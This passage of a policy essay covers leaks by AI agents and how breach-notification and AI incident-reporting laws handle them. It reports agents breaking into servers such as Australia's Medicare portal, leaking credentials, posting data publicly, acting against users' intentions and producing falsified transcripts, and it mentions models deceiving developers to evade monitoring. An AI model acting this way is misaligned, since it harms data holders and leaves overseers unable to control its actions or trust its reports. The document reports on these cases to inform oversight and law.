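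Attackers had stolen prompts from three hosting providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS in total, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. In the other two thefts, Dragos had sent some of the stolen prompts under Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to stop the provider from storing them.

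The pattern of stolen keys gave some clues about how the thefts worked. Some keys came from requests that a provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. Keys sent to two different providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that the same attacker had got into both providers. The keys aren't enough to identify the attacker or prove that real customers' prompts were taken, although Dragos considers it almost certain that they were, because the same systems handled the keys and the prompts.

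Some of the canaries were triggered without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to offer the cheapest access to models, some sellers logged and read the prompts they handled. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention.

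A fetched link may have an innocent explanation. The Chinese developer MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security system had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax found no sign, apart from the opened links, that prompts or responses had reached anyone else. An opened link is therefore weaker evidence than a used key. A security scanner may well open a link to check whether it is dangerous, but such a check is no reason to log in to a stranger's cloud account and add a user.

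Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it to the unnamed lab's model, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

In at least one related case, the leak began with an AI agent. Together AI, which hosts models for other companies, had kept samples of customers' prompts in a private store for testing. One of its coding agents then published a credential for that store on GitHub, and an intruder used it to download the samples. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The prompts dated from June and July, and Together AI notified customers in November in *Security event*.

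OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such hosts, removed three providers after Dragos's report. It also withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints (the points through which it reaches particular models), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to notices from three companies and says that not all affected providers had published one. OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method so it can keep running the tests itself.

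### How much a silent canary proves

A canary that someone uses is strong evidence of a leak, but one that nobody uses is only weak evidence that the data is safe. Suppose a leak takes a share f of the records at random, and the data holder has planted c canaries among them. The leak misses any one canary with probability 1 − f, and misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^c. So the chance that it takes at least one is:

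1 − (1 − f)^c

If the leak takes a tenth of the data and there are 20 canaries, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

The data holder learns nothing, however, until someone uses a stolen canary. If each stolen canary is used with probability 0.2, any given canary produces a signal with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the chance of at least one signal from 20 canaries is 1 − 0.98^20, or only 33%. The data holder would need about 150 canaries to raise that chance to 95%.

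Suppose the data holder initially put the chance of a leak at 50%. A leak would produce no signal 67% of the time, and a signal would never appear without a leak. After hearing nothing, the data holder should still put the chance of a leak at 0.67 / (0.67 + 1), or 40%.

Even 33% may be too high, because it is based on the assumption that a thief decides separately whether to try each canary. A thief may instead try all the stolen keys or none. If the chance of trying them all is 20%, the chance of a signal falls to 20% × 88%, or about 18%, and adding more canaries cannot raise it above 20%.

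How likely thieves are to use the bait depends a lot on what it is. They want cloud keys because they can spend other people's money with them. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* how six rented machines stole 53 planted AWS keys from decoy servers and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. A fake customer record is much less attractive and may produce a signal only if someone writes to the address in it.

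Canaries are least useful for small, selective leaks, which agents can easily cause. If the company in the mailbox example has 20 canaries among 100,000 customer records, a random leak of forty records has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The chance might be even lower in practice, because the agent looked up people who had written to the support mailbox, and a fake customer never writes in unless someone arranges it.

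### Investigators on the operator's premises

Outsiders can get a much more complete account of what happened if the operator gives them access to internal information. In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information from all four companies. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Outsiders probably could not have found most of these incidents from public records.

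After OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR set out what outside investigators would need to examine a serious incident. According to The Decoder, these needs include complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

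OpenAI agreed to a narrower one. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and enough computing access to analyse them quickly.

The three had seven questions to answer and worked mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and its feedback led the authors to change some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

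Critics argued that the team was too small and its brief too narrow, and that nobody should call a report independent if its subject can edit it. They pointed out that future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. They also objected that the investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators had relied heavily on another OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident.

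Wijk and colleagues describe these limits in their report but still think it was valuable to bring in outsiders early, while OpenAI's own investigation was under way. They call this "an excellent precedent". They also state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

That statement addresses the worry about redactions fairly well, especially as the published findings include some that embarrass OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts. It doesn't address the complaint about scope, because investigators can't report on events they had no permission to examine. The questions were also about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so a data holder who wanted to know exactly which of its files had leaked would need a different investigation.

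Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators standing access, so outsiders no longer have to wait for an invitation after each incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

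OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce had previously found OpenAI's agents in public records without the company's help. It can now compare such records with what OpenAI holds, if its agreed scope allows.

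Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither is specifically about data leaks. Most operators are ordinary companies with no evaluator on site. If one of their agents emails customer records to a stranger, the recipient will probably be the first outsider to notice.

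## The case for relying on existing breach-notification law

When a company learns that its AI agent has sent customer records to a stranger, it has to decide whom to tell. Many countries already have breach-notification laws for this, which apply whether a clerk or a language model sent the data. People who favor relying on these laws think this is the right approach because a customer whose bank details have gone to a stranger needs the same warning in either case. They also argue that a law based on what happened to the data doesn't need rewriting each time the technology changes.

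Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, comes closest to holding this view. Its guidance, *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), treats an agent as a means by which an organisation processes personal data, so the organisation has the same duties as it would with any other software. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the agency also warns that adding an agent usually changes the processing enough to require a new compliance review.

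Others argue more generally against multiplying reporting duties. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting a coming federal reporting rule into existing requirements. The lawyer Tim Hickman, quoted by White & Case (2026), points out that many businesses already face parallel reporting duties under several EU laws for a single incident. Neither was talking about AI agents, but a new AI reporting duty would add to these existing requirements.

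### From breach to notice under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the broadest of these rules. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. That covers the main ways agents leak personal data. A tool that secretly copies emails causes an unlawful disclosure, and an agent that uploads customers' bills to a public page causes an accidental one. A weakness alone doesn't count, so if Microsoft is right that nobody exploited the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, there was no breach to report.

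The duty to report falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. An agent isn't a legal person and can't be a controller, so in the mailbox example the duty belongs to the company. Article 33 requires the company to notify the national regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the company takes longer than 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

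The GDPR doesn't define "aware". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its breach-notification guidelines that a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly, and the notification period does not run during that time. In one of the Board's examples, which is very close to the mailbox leak, somebody tells an organisation that they have received a customer's data by mistake and supplies evidence, and the organisation is aware from that moment.

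Three days is a short time to reconstruct an agent run with hundreds of steps, but the controller can report what it knows before it has finished reading the traces and add the rest later. Organisations often do this. Of the 292 new notifications that AEPD (2026) lists by type for June 2026, 149 were initial reports and 143 were complete. Organisations also sent 185 updates to earlier notifications.

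A controller doesn't have to notify the regulator of a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. Recital 85 of the GDPR requires the controller to show this, so an organisation that doesn't know what happened can't easily use the exception. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected only when the risk to them is likely to be high. Even a controller that tells nobody must document the breach, its effects and the response, so that the regulator can check the decision.

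### The first agent attack reported in Spain

At least one attack by an agent has already been reported through this procedure. On 14 September 2026 the AEPD published a post about the first notification it had received of a breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent, which used a "known language model", scanned generic files for weaknesses and then logged in. It searched the application for flaws on its own, found one, and used it to change personal data and reach invoices. Changing the personal data would have been a breach under the GDPR even if the agent had never reached the invoices.

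Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of the AEPD, stressed that the information came from the affected organisation's own notification and needed further analysis, according to Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*. He said that one notification can't establish a trend, and that the use of a particular model doesn't mean that the model or its provider was compromised, or that the tool was designed for malicious work.

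It is also unclear who was behind the agent. The AEPD described it as "an instrument" for linking the stages of the attack. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, takes this to mean that a person used it deliberately. If so, this was an ordinary break-in with a new tool, which is the easiest kind of case for breach law, and it is much weaker evidence about leaks caused by a company's own agent making a mistake.

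Still, the case unfolded as supporters of existing law would expect. The organisation could report what had happened to its data without knowing whose agent had done it, and the regulator could warn others early in its analysis. Pérez Bes concluded that attacks would get faster but that basics such as limiting access, fixing vulnerabilities and controlling suppliers would still matter.

"First" here means the first case in which an organisation recognised that an agent was involved and told the regulator. The AEPD received 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026. The GDPR does not require a notification to state whether an AI agent was involved, so the AEPD may well have handled other breaches involving agents without knowing it.

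### Access and acquisition in American law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's breach rule, but every state has a breach law. For leaks by agents, the most important difference between these laws is whether unauthorised access is enough to trigger them. It can be in a few states, including Florida and New York, but most require that someone without authority acquired the data. If an agent has read records and nobody can tell whether they went anywhere, the incident probably meets Florida's test but may not meet California's, which requires acquisition.

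In California, a business must notify residents if an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if the business reasonably believes so. The law covers a name combined with a listed item, such as a driving-licence number or medical information, and a username or email address with its password. Since 1 January 2026, the business has had to notify residents within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach, though it may take longer if it needs to determine the scope of the breach or if the police need a delay. If more than 500 residents are affected, it must also send the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying residents.

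California's law has an exception for data that an "employee or agent" of the business acquires in good faith for the purposes of the business, provided that no further unauthorised disclosure follows. Legislators wrote it with human representatives in mind, long before AI agents existed. A company whose AI agent read too many files would probably try to rely on the exception, at least by analogy, but it would not help if the agent had posted the files publicly.

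The federal health-privacy rules, known as HIPAA, reverse the burden of proof. If a hospital, insurer or other covered organisation uses or discloses patients' information in a way the rules don't permit, the law presumes a breach. The organisation can escape notification only by showing a low probability that anyone compromised the information. Its assessment must consider at least four things:

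- what kind of information it was, and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used it or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since

If the organisation can't show this, it has up to 60 days from discovery to tell the patients. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must tell the federal health department at the same time. If more than 500 of those affected live in one state, it must also tell the news media there.

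Companies listed on US stock exchanges have another duty under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires them to make a public filing within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The incident need not involve personal data, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule that an accidental event can qualify, so a leak by a company's own agent could count. But few accidental leaks will be large enough to matter to investors.

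### Australia and the EU's NIS2 directive

Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme covers personal information that is lost, or that is accessed or disclosed without authorisation. The organisation must notify the Information Commissioner and the people affected if a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to any of them is likely, unless it has acted in time to prevent the harm. Unusually, an organisation that only has reasonable grounds to suspect such a breach must still assess it promptly and take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days, so it can't lawfully ignore an ambiguous log entry that gives it those grounds.

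NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, protects services more than people and applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. They must report any significant incident to a national authority or response team, whether or not it involves personal data. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

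The table compares the main rules. It also includes CIRCIA, a US law on incidents at critical infrastructure, whose reporting duties have not yet begun.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | When logs are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Accidental or unlawful loss or alteration of personal data, or unauthorised disclosure or access | The controller | Regulator; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible, for the regulator; no fixed limit for people | Report, unless the controller can show that a risk is unlikely |
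| California | Acquisition of listed data by an unauthorised person, or reasonable belief in it | The business that owns or licenses the data | Residents; also the attorney general, if over 500 are affected | 30 days from discovery for residents | Possibly no report, if nothing else points to acquisition |
| HIPAA | Use or disclosure of health information that the rules don't permit | Health-care providers, insurers and similar bodies | Patients and the health department; sometimes the media | 60 days from discovery for patients | Presume a breach |
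| SEC Item 1.05 | An incident that the company judges material | Listed companies | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days from that judgement | Judge from whatever evidence remains |
| Australia | Access, disclosure or loss that is likely to cause serious harm | Government agencies and most larger businesses | Commissioner and the people affected | As soon as practicable; 30 days to assess a suspicion | Assess the suspicion from other evidence |
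| NIS2 | A significant incident | Organisations in listed sectors | National authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Report if serious harm is possible, even if unproven |
| CIRCIA (pending) | A qualifying cyber incident | Covered critical-infrastructure organisations | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Report on reasonable belief |

### Pending changes in Brussels and Washington

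The GDPR's notification rule may soon become weaker. At present a controller must notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to create a risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, under which a controller would have to notify the regulator only if a high risk is likely, and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The same threshold already applies to telling the people affected, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, which also mentions a common notification template and a list of situations likely to create a high risk. The European Data Protection Board adopted a version of the template in June 2026 and consulted on it until August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

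The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the 96 hours and would also change which breaches organisations must report, but no obligation has changed yet (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done by 22 October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In March, the EU's heads of government asked for a deal on all such packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Until there is a deal, the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold still apply.

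The package also deals with the complaint about parallel duties. The Commission wanted a single EU portal where an organisation could report an incident under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws. The member states instead want one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains. Hickman expected even the single portal to help little, because it would not cover every duty that one incident can trigger.

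The reporting requirements of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) have not yet taken effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Once it takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others can do so voluntarily, on a form that CISA expanded in November.

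### Five thousand records and no log

The differences between these rules matter most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose an online pharmacy runs an agent on its own computers to correct delivery addresses. An employee checking the database log finds that six weeks ago the agent's account read 5,000 customer records, with names and prescriptions, although the task needed about fifty. The pharmacy deletes agent traces after 30 days, and its records of outgoing traffic show only encrypted connections to the mail and cloud services it uses every day. The pharmacy therefore knows that the agent read the records, but cannot tell why or whether it sent them anywhere.

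Under the GDPR, the pharmacy first has to decide whether the incident was a breach. It could argue that its own software read its own files and that no outsider was involved. This would be a good argument if a trace showed that the agent had loaded the records by mistake and discarded them, and the pharmacy would then probably only need to document the incident internally. Without the trace, it can't rule out a disclosure. The European Data Protection Board warns of a similar problem in its published examples of ransomware attacks. A missing log entry does not prove that no data left, because the attacker may have edited the logs. Even if nobody tampered with the pharmacy's logs, without the trace it still can't tell whether data left.

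Prescriptions are health data, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, and the pharmacy can't show that harm is unlikely. The safe course is to notify the regulator within 72 hours, say that it doesn't know whether the data leaked, and keep investigating. The pharmacy may also have to tell the 5,000 customers, depending on whether a high risk to them is likely.

If the Commission's proposed threshold became law, whether the pharmacy had to tell the regulator would depend on that same uncertain question. The pharmacy could say that, without evidence of a disclosure, it has no reason to think a high risk likely. Missing logs, which now weigh in favour of reporting, would then tend to weigh against it.

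Under HIPAA, the pharmacy has to notify unless it can show that the reading was permitted or that the chance of compromise is low. The rules generally limit the use of patient information to the minimum necessary for a task, and the agent read a hundred times that amount. Of the four factors, the first counts against the pharmacy because names and prescriptions are sensitive and identify the patients. The pharmacy can't answer the second or third because it doesn't know who, if anyone, received the records, and it has done nothing about the fourth. It might invoke an exception for staff who see information unintentionally and in good faith, but the rule describes people working under the organisation's authority, and whether software would qualify is unclear. Most likely, the pharmacy has 60 days to write to all 5,000 patients and tell the health department.

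**California's breach law** requires the pharmacy to give notice only if it has reason to believe that an unauthorised person acquired the records. The database log shows that the pharmacy's own agent read them, and there is no evidence that anyone else received them. A cautious lawyer might still advise giving notice, but the pharmacy could defend staying silent more easily here than under the other two regimes. A real pharmacy in California would usually have to notify anyway, because of HIPAA. A car-hire firm whose agent had read 5,000 driving-licence numbers would have no such second duty, and its customers might never find out what happened.

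All three laws cover the agent, as supporters of existing law would predict. They give different results because they treat missing evidence differently, and evidence can be missing after any kind of leak. California could adopt HIPAA's presumption so that the Californian customers get a warning, and that reform would not need to mention AI.

### Data that is not personal

The most obvious gap in the GDPR, HIPAA and the state breach laws is that they do not apply to information that isn't about anyone. The contest result that OpenAI's model posted on GitHub contained no personal data, and screenshots of a software vendor's unreleased features often wouldn't either.

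Other laws cover some leaks of business and government data. NIS2 covers business data if the incident is significant, and the EU's detailed rules for cloud companies, managed service providers and some other digital businesses count the theft of the company's trade secrets as significant. In the US, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K applies if the loss is material. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that coming US rules will require federal contractors to report breaches of "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified government material, within 72 hours. Contracts often require a supplier to tell its customer about a leak, though outsiders can't see how often suppliers comply.

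That still leaves many ordinary companies free to say nothing about a leak of their own plans or code. Supporters of existing law can reasonably ask why the public should be told, since a company that leaks its own secrets bears most of the loss and already knows about it. This argument holds for the data, but some people want to hear about the contest posting because an agent got past its controls, and that concern is the main argument for AI-specific reporting duties.

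### Operators with no duty to tell the data holder

Breach laws leave a harder gap when agents reach into other organisations' systems. The laws do cover a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. Under the GDPR, such a company is a processor and must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. California requires a business that maintains data for someone else to tell the owner immediately, and HIPAA has a similar rule for contractors. When a coding agent at Together AI published the credential that exposed customers' stored prompts, the company was in roughly this position, at least for any prompts that contained personal data.

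These duties depend on an existing relationship. An operator whose agent breaks into a stranger's server is not that stranger's processor or contractor. Because the breach happened in the data holder's systems, the data holder must notify, even if the operator knows far more about it. Breach law generally doesn't require the operator to share what it knows. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal was a case of this kind.

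An operator may have other reasons to disclose a leak, including the threat of lawsuits and prosecution. OpenAI did reportedly contact dozens of organisations that its agents had targeted. But a company that fears a lawsuit may also stay silent to avoid providing evidence for one.

A better reply is that legislators could close the gap with a short amendment extending the processor's duty to anyone who learns that a system under their control has taken protected data without authority. The duty would apply equally if the system were a security scanner that had accessed the wrong network, so it would fit the principle that the cause of a breach doesn't matter. But supporters can't claim that present law already imposes this duty.

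### Clocks that start only on awareness

Most of the deadlines begin when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, discovers it or reasonably believes it has occurred. This may be the most serious weakness for leaks by agents, because such leaks are so easy to miss. An operator that never searches its agents' traces may never trigger a deadline, which gives it some reason not to search.

Existing laws partly address the failure to detect leaks. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence, so a hospital can't put off the deadline by ignoring its logs. In Australia, an organisation must assess a possible breach once it suspects one. The GDPR separately requires appropriate security, and its recital 87 refers to measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. A regulator could therefore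 penalise a company for failing to detect a leak, even if the company reported it promptly once it knew.

These provisions have no effect on a leak that remains hidden, because the regulator has to find out about it before it can act. It is also unsettled how much diligence is reasonable for agents. A hospital would probably have to act on an alert, but it is much less clear that it would have to read back through months of tool calls that raised none.

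Organisations that know about a breach don't always report it promptly, either. On 2 April 2025 the AEPD itself sent a document with other people's personal information to the wrong recipient. It reported the breach on 9 September, more than five months after becoming aware of it, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD notified a breach five months after learning about it* (2026).

Supporters of existing law can fairly answer that a separate duty to report AI incidents would also miss leaks that nobody has noticed. It would help with those leaks only if it required operators to search for them, and legislators could add that requirement to breach law just as easily.

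## The case for a separate duty to report AI incidents

Supporters of a separate duty to report AI incidents are more concerned about incidents that someone knows about and can lawfully keep quiet than about leaks nobody has noticed. They argue that the operator may be the only one who knows about an incident, that the cause may lie in a model many other organisations use, and that reports made under breach law don't cover failed attempts.

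In SB 53, a 2025 law by state senator Scott Wiener, California's legislature found AI developers' voluntary disclosures too uneven and concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, though The Decoder describes this as a request to the companies, not a call for a law. In November 2026, an Australian government review recommended considering compulsory reporting after an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

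### The operator that knew first

The Medicare break-in shows that an operator can know about an incident before the data holder does. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister gave to the Australian parliament, dates the break-in to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review, which searched stored traces of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public.

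According to that email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or other personal information. If it reached none, Australia's breach scheme probably did not require anyone to report that a foreign company's software had run commands on a government health server, because the scheme covers only personal information.

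A deadline might have led to an earlier report. With a limit of 72 hours from 12 August, as in New York's new AI law, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. With California's 15-day limit, it would have had until 27 August, still two weeks before the email. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

This agent apparently took no personal data, so breach law would not cover the incident even if legislators extended it to any operator whose system takes protected data, as supporters of existing law could propose. The extended duty would also have to cover program files and server settings, and it would then not be much like a breach law.

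### Causes in the model, and attempts that fail

A breach notice covers what happened to one organisation's data, so it is of limited use to a regulator when the same fault affects many organisations. Coding agents exposed screenshots from more than 300 organisations on GitHub, and each could have treated its own case as one developer's mistake. The pattern became visible only when Glow searched across all of them. A single company could not easily have worked out from its own images how far the model was the cause.

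When the cause lies in the model, the data holder can't fix it. Services Australia could repair its portal, but the agent could move on to the next website. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause. The Decoder reports that, for the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, which only the developer or someone it gives access to can do.

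Breach notices also leave out failed attempts. Shortly before the agent got into the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It was working on the same task both times, and the different outcomes may have depended more on the websites than on the agent. Breach law doesn't cover the failed attempt because no data was taken. But a regulator that hears only about successful attempts can't tell how often agents try.

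### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, in Article 73, and another for the most advanced general-purpose models, in Article 55. Both depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
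- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The fundamental-rights clause comes closest to covering data leaks. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copies customer records without authority may well infringe that right. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the clause to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". A leak of forty customer records would hardly qualify, though a leak of a million medical records might. The property clause is little help with trade secrets, because the Commission judges damage mainly by whether the owner can still use the property, and the owner can still use a file after someone copies it.

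*Article 73* of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the Commission's draft, altering log files may count as such a change, so the rule could help anyone trying to reconstruct a leak.

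Article 73 officially applies from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it has any effect yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply, in December 2027 for most uses.

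Article 55 matters more for agents because it applies to the companies that make the underlying models. These companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The amendment did not delay this duty, according to the National Law Review. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment also gave the AI Office powers, in force since 27 July 2026, to demand information from model providers and fine them.

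A voluntary code of practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The other deadlines for first reports match those in Article 73. Companies must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, so it would answer some of METR's questions.

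If an agent hacks into a server and copies data, the incident seems to belong in the five-day category. A company could dispute this, because the code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and an attack that only copies program files may not cause any of the four harms. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an unreleased model that attacks a server outside the EU, as in the Medicare case. The company whose support-mailbox agent emailed forty customer records to a stranger would not have to report anything under Article 55, because the agent did not attack anything and the company is not a model provider.

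Under the code, companies should also provide data on near misses, but only when these seem connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. Repeated failed break-ins would not trigger a report by themselves.

### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition has four parts:

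- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it

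The law covers exfiltration only of the model itself. If an agent copies another organisation's customer database, that alone does not meet the definition. Even theft of the model's weights does not have to be reported under the first part until somebody is hurt. The law also counts an unsupervised cyberattack as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the Medicare break-in fell far below the threshold for harm.

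The deception clause could cover some leaks, such as an upload that an agent hid from its developer's monitoring. The developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It has a lot of discretion in that decision and a reason to say no. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

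New York's law has the same gap. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's four-part definition almost word for word. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The reporting duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), begins on 1 January 2027.

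The incident-reporting rules in California and New York don't require the developer to tell the organisation whose data the agent took. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York's may share it with other government bodies, but neither list includes private companies. So even if these laws covered a leak, the data holder might not hear about it from the state.

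| Rule | Who must report | First deadline | Does copying someone else's data count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Only if it infringes rights on a large scale | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of the most advanced models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Possibly, if the agent hacked its way in | In force; the code is voluntary |
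| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours | Not by itself | In force |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Not by itself | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| Australian proposal | Frontier developers | Not yet set | Probably, if the agent hacked its way in | Legislation planned for 2027 |

### Plans in Canberra, Washington and London

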